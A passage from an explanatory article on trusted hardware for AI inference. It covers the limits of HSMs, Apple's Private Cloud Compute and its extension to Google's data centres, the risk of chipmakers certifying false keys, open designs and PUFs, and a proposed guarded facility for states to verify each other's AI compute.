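16 GB ÷ 128 KB = 125,000 modules

A large network HSM doesn't solve the problem either, because even one with 64 MB of storage would hold only 1/250 of the model.

The owner could keep the encrypted weights on an ordinary disk and pass them through the module as needed. But a model of this kind uses nearly all its weights for every token, and the YubiHSM 2 has a 12-megabit USB connection:

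16 × 10<sup>9</sup> bytes × 8 ÷ (12 × 10<sup>6</sup> bits per second) ≈ 10,700 seconds

That is about three hours per token, before the module has done any calculations.

A bigger module would be hard to build because the resin traps heat. An HSM on a plug-in card uses about 25 watts, while one H100 GPU can use 700. Certification often takes more than a year, so a certified AI module might be outdated by the time it went on sale.

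#### Splitting the work

A company can still keep its keys and the rules for using them in a hardware security module (HSM) and run the model on an ordinary server. For example, if the HSM holds the key that signs answers, the server sends it the hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer to sign. An intruder who takes over the server can't copy the key, so he can't sign anything after the company locks him out. The HSM can also limit and log the signatures.

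But the HSM cannot check the hashes. The operator can run a cheap model, send the hash of an expensive one, and get a valid signature. The prompt and the weights are also readable in the server's memory.

A company can combine the two by using a hardware security module (HSM) as a key broker, which releases a key only to a TEE that passes attestation. Microsoft Azure sells this service as secure key release. An attacker who can forge the attestation evidence will still get the key, and once released, the key is only as safe as the TEE that received it.

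The prices in this table are approximate:

| Hardware | Physical resistance | Trusted code | Memory and speed | What it can attest | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart card or secure element | High, often AVA_VAN.5 | A small operating system and small apps | Kilobytes of working memory, a few signatures a second | A key in a genuine device | A few dollars |
| HSM | High, and the best models erase their keys on intrusion | Closed firmware, sometimes with the owner's programs | Kilobytes to tens of megabytes for keys, up to thousands of signatures a second | A key and the rules for its use, on some models also the program | $650 to tens of thousands of dollars |
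| Consumer trusted hardware | Varies, weak for a separate TPM | Little for keys, but the whole operating system for an AI app | Enough for small and medium models, but only outside the protected part | A key, an app or the boot record | Included in the device |
| Server TEE with confidential GPU | Low against someone who taps the memory | Firmware, a kernel and the AI server | Hundreds of gigabytes, close to full speed | A whole virtual machine and the GPU | A few dollars an hour per GPU, or hundreds of thousands of dollars for an eight-GPU server |

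### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies some methods of dedicated secure hardware to servers large enough for AI models. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the original design in 2024, which used custom servers built around Apple's own chips.

At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data centre, several teams check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys in the server's Secure Enclave. The certificate therefore also works as a custody endorsement, and a user's device won't send data to a server without a valid one. Apple has commissioned independent audits of its controls over this process.

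The servers run only code Apple has signed. They have no remote command line or debugging tools, and they can send out only logs and metrics in a format Apple has specified beforehand. Each server deletes the user's data after answering. It also encrypts its data volume with a new random key at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

#### Making a stolen server less useful

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes a skilled attacker with physical access in its threat model. It accepts that such an attacker may compromise some servers, and tries to prevent anyone with a compromised server from getting a particular person's requests. It calls this approach target diffusion.

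A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The load balancer therefore can't identify the user when it suggests a small group of servers for the request. The user's device then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has compromised 10 of 10,000 servers and that each device encrypts its request to 50. The chance that a request is readable by at least one compromised server is

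1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 4.9%

The attacker could read up to one request in twenty but couldn't choose whose. To read about half of one person's requests, he would need to compromise 140 servers instead of 10. Apple aims to make targeting a particular person require an attack so wide that someone would probably detect it.

#### What outsiders can inspect

Apple puts the measurements of all PCC code in a public log, and users' devices accept only servers whose measurements are in it. Apple promised to publish the matching software within 90 days, along with tools for running it on a Mac. Outside researchers have used these tools. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a $150,000 reward for a serious flaw in the servers' start-up software.

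The published software includes the operating system, applications and other executables, so researchers can study what happens to a prompt. Apple's description doesn't mention publishing the model's weights. A user can learn that a server runs an approved release, but can't compare its model with a public copy, as they could with an open-weight model.

Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a 2024 review based only on Apple's announcement, called the design excellent but noted that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, runs the original servers, writes the software, certifies the keys and writes the iPhone code that checks all this. If Apple certified a key outside any real PCC server, its holder could sign evidence with a measurement from the public log. The log wouldn't expose this, because the measurement would belong to a genuine release. The main obstacles to such a forgery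 are the outside observer and the number of employees who would have to take part.

#### PCC in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to machines it doesn't make. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some of the most demanding requests go to Google's cloud, where the machines use Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still has to approve all the software.

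Apple doesn't rely on TDX alone to keep the host out. It also treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, subject to the same inspection and access rules. Google Cloud says this software is open source and that the two companies developed it together. The keys that decrypt requests are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a bug in the AI server is less likely to expose them. An HSM similarly keeps keys separate from the application, but here the keys are on the same kind of hardware as the model.

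Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in PCC. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence under at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who had stolen an Intel key, as in TEE.fail, would also have to defeat the other vendor's check. Apple didn't name the vendors in its announcement. If Google is one of them, the second root gives less protection against Google, which operates the data center.

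### The maker's signature

All the hardware in the table depends on its maker's keys in the same way. As Gloria Z notes, a forger who can certify keys doesn't need the chip, so even a perfect enclosure wouldn't stop the forgery.

One danger is that someone steals copies of keys kept at the factory. In 2015 the news site The Intercept reported that British and American spies had broken into Gemalto, a large SIM card maker, to steal the cards' secret keys. Gemalto agreed that an intrusion had probably occurred but denied a massive theft. Makers can avoid keeping copies, as Apple does by collecting only the public half of each Secure Enclave's identity key during manufacture. Apple later uses that public key to check attestation requests from phones and computers.

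A maker can still issue a false certificate for a key that belongs to no real device. Certificate authorities normally keep their signing keys in HSMs, which makes the keys hard to steal. But an HSM doesn't stop authorised employees from signing something false, whether by choice or under a court order. A public list of every certified device, like Apple's ledger for Google's machines, would make a false certificate easier to find if someone compared the list with the actual machines.

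Another remedy is to use several makers and operators. The Ritual engineer points out that this improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. If five independent operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has returned a different result. But all five receive the prompt, and any of them could leak it. Comparing AI answers is also harder than comparing ordinary results, because identical models on different hardware often produce slightly different text.

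### Open designs and keys from silicon

Some engineers want the root of trust itself to be open to inspection. OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip, and Caliptra is an open design for a component that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that open designs have already reached products such as Chromebooks. The Czech company Tropic Square sells a secure element with an open architecture, which the cryptocurrency wallet maker Trezor uses.

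Anyone can search such a design for mistakes, but a buyer still can't easily tell whether the factory followed it. The maker still decides which keys to certify. These chips only help a larger processor start and identify itself. They don't run AI models or encrypt a server's memory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal to seal AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, as HSMs are. Each chip would share its enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", possibly based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, which would monitor all the chip's instructions and data. Ansari says such monitoring still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then four more years to deploy it widely. Nobody has yet published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

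A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) derives its key from tiny, accidental differences between chips, so the maker never needs to know the key or keep a copy. In one common type of PUF, each memory cell tends to start as either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and every chip has its own pattern. A few cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip uses stored correction data to recover the same key each time. The key doesn't exist while the chip is off.

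Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) are already on sale, but they are not always unclonable. In 2013 Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues cloned one by altering a second chip with an ion beam. Gloria Z suggests PUFs as a way to avoid trusting the maker about keys, but someone still has to certify which public keys came from genuine chips, and could include a false one.

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to combine a PUF, an open design and a way to inspect finished chips without destroying them. According to the Ritual engineer, developing the PUF-based signing chip is a four-year programme, and the complete TEE still needs a feasibility study.

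### A guarded building made of ordinary parts

If no chip is acceptable to everyone, people can instead guard the building that houses the hardware. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designs such a facility for two rival states that want to check each other's AI data centres. Cankaya doubts that they could ever agree on a trusted processor. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

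In Cankaya's proposal, the two states have to agree only on simple optical parts, such as glass fibres that split a light signal and links that carry data in one direction. The check works like this:

1. Splitters copy the data centre's network traffic to small devices called taps. The taps hash the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to an isolated system inside the data centre.
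3. Each state has its own trusted computer there. Both check the data against the hashes and run the declared model again to see whether it produces the recorded output.
4. A short verdict leaves the building only if the two computers agree.

Guards, cameras and surprise inspections protect the equipment. The design doesn't have to catch every violation, because a state that wants to cheat secretly can't afford to be caught once. Cheating doesn't pay if

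chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Ansari likewise argues that hardware for AI treaties should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, and that absolute protection against tampering is the wrong standard.

This removes the chip maker's power to certify false evidence, since neither state relies on a signature from the other's hardware, but both must rely on guards and inspectors instead. Ordinary users would also lose some privacy, because the operator must keep their prompts and answers, or be able to reproduce them, in case the inspectors choose them later. Apple designed PCC to delete prompts and answers immediately.

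The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole facility. Cankaya wants the facility to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and to use parts already on sale, although the small computers that control the re-runs may need custom chips. The two states would also have to agree on how to tell a deliberate violation from a technical fault, which the draft leaves open.
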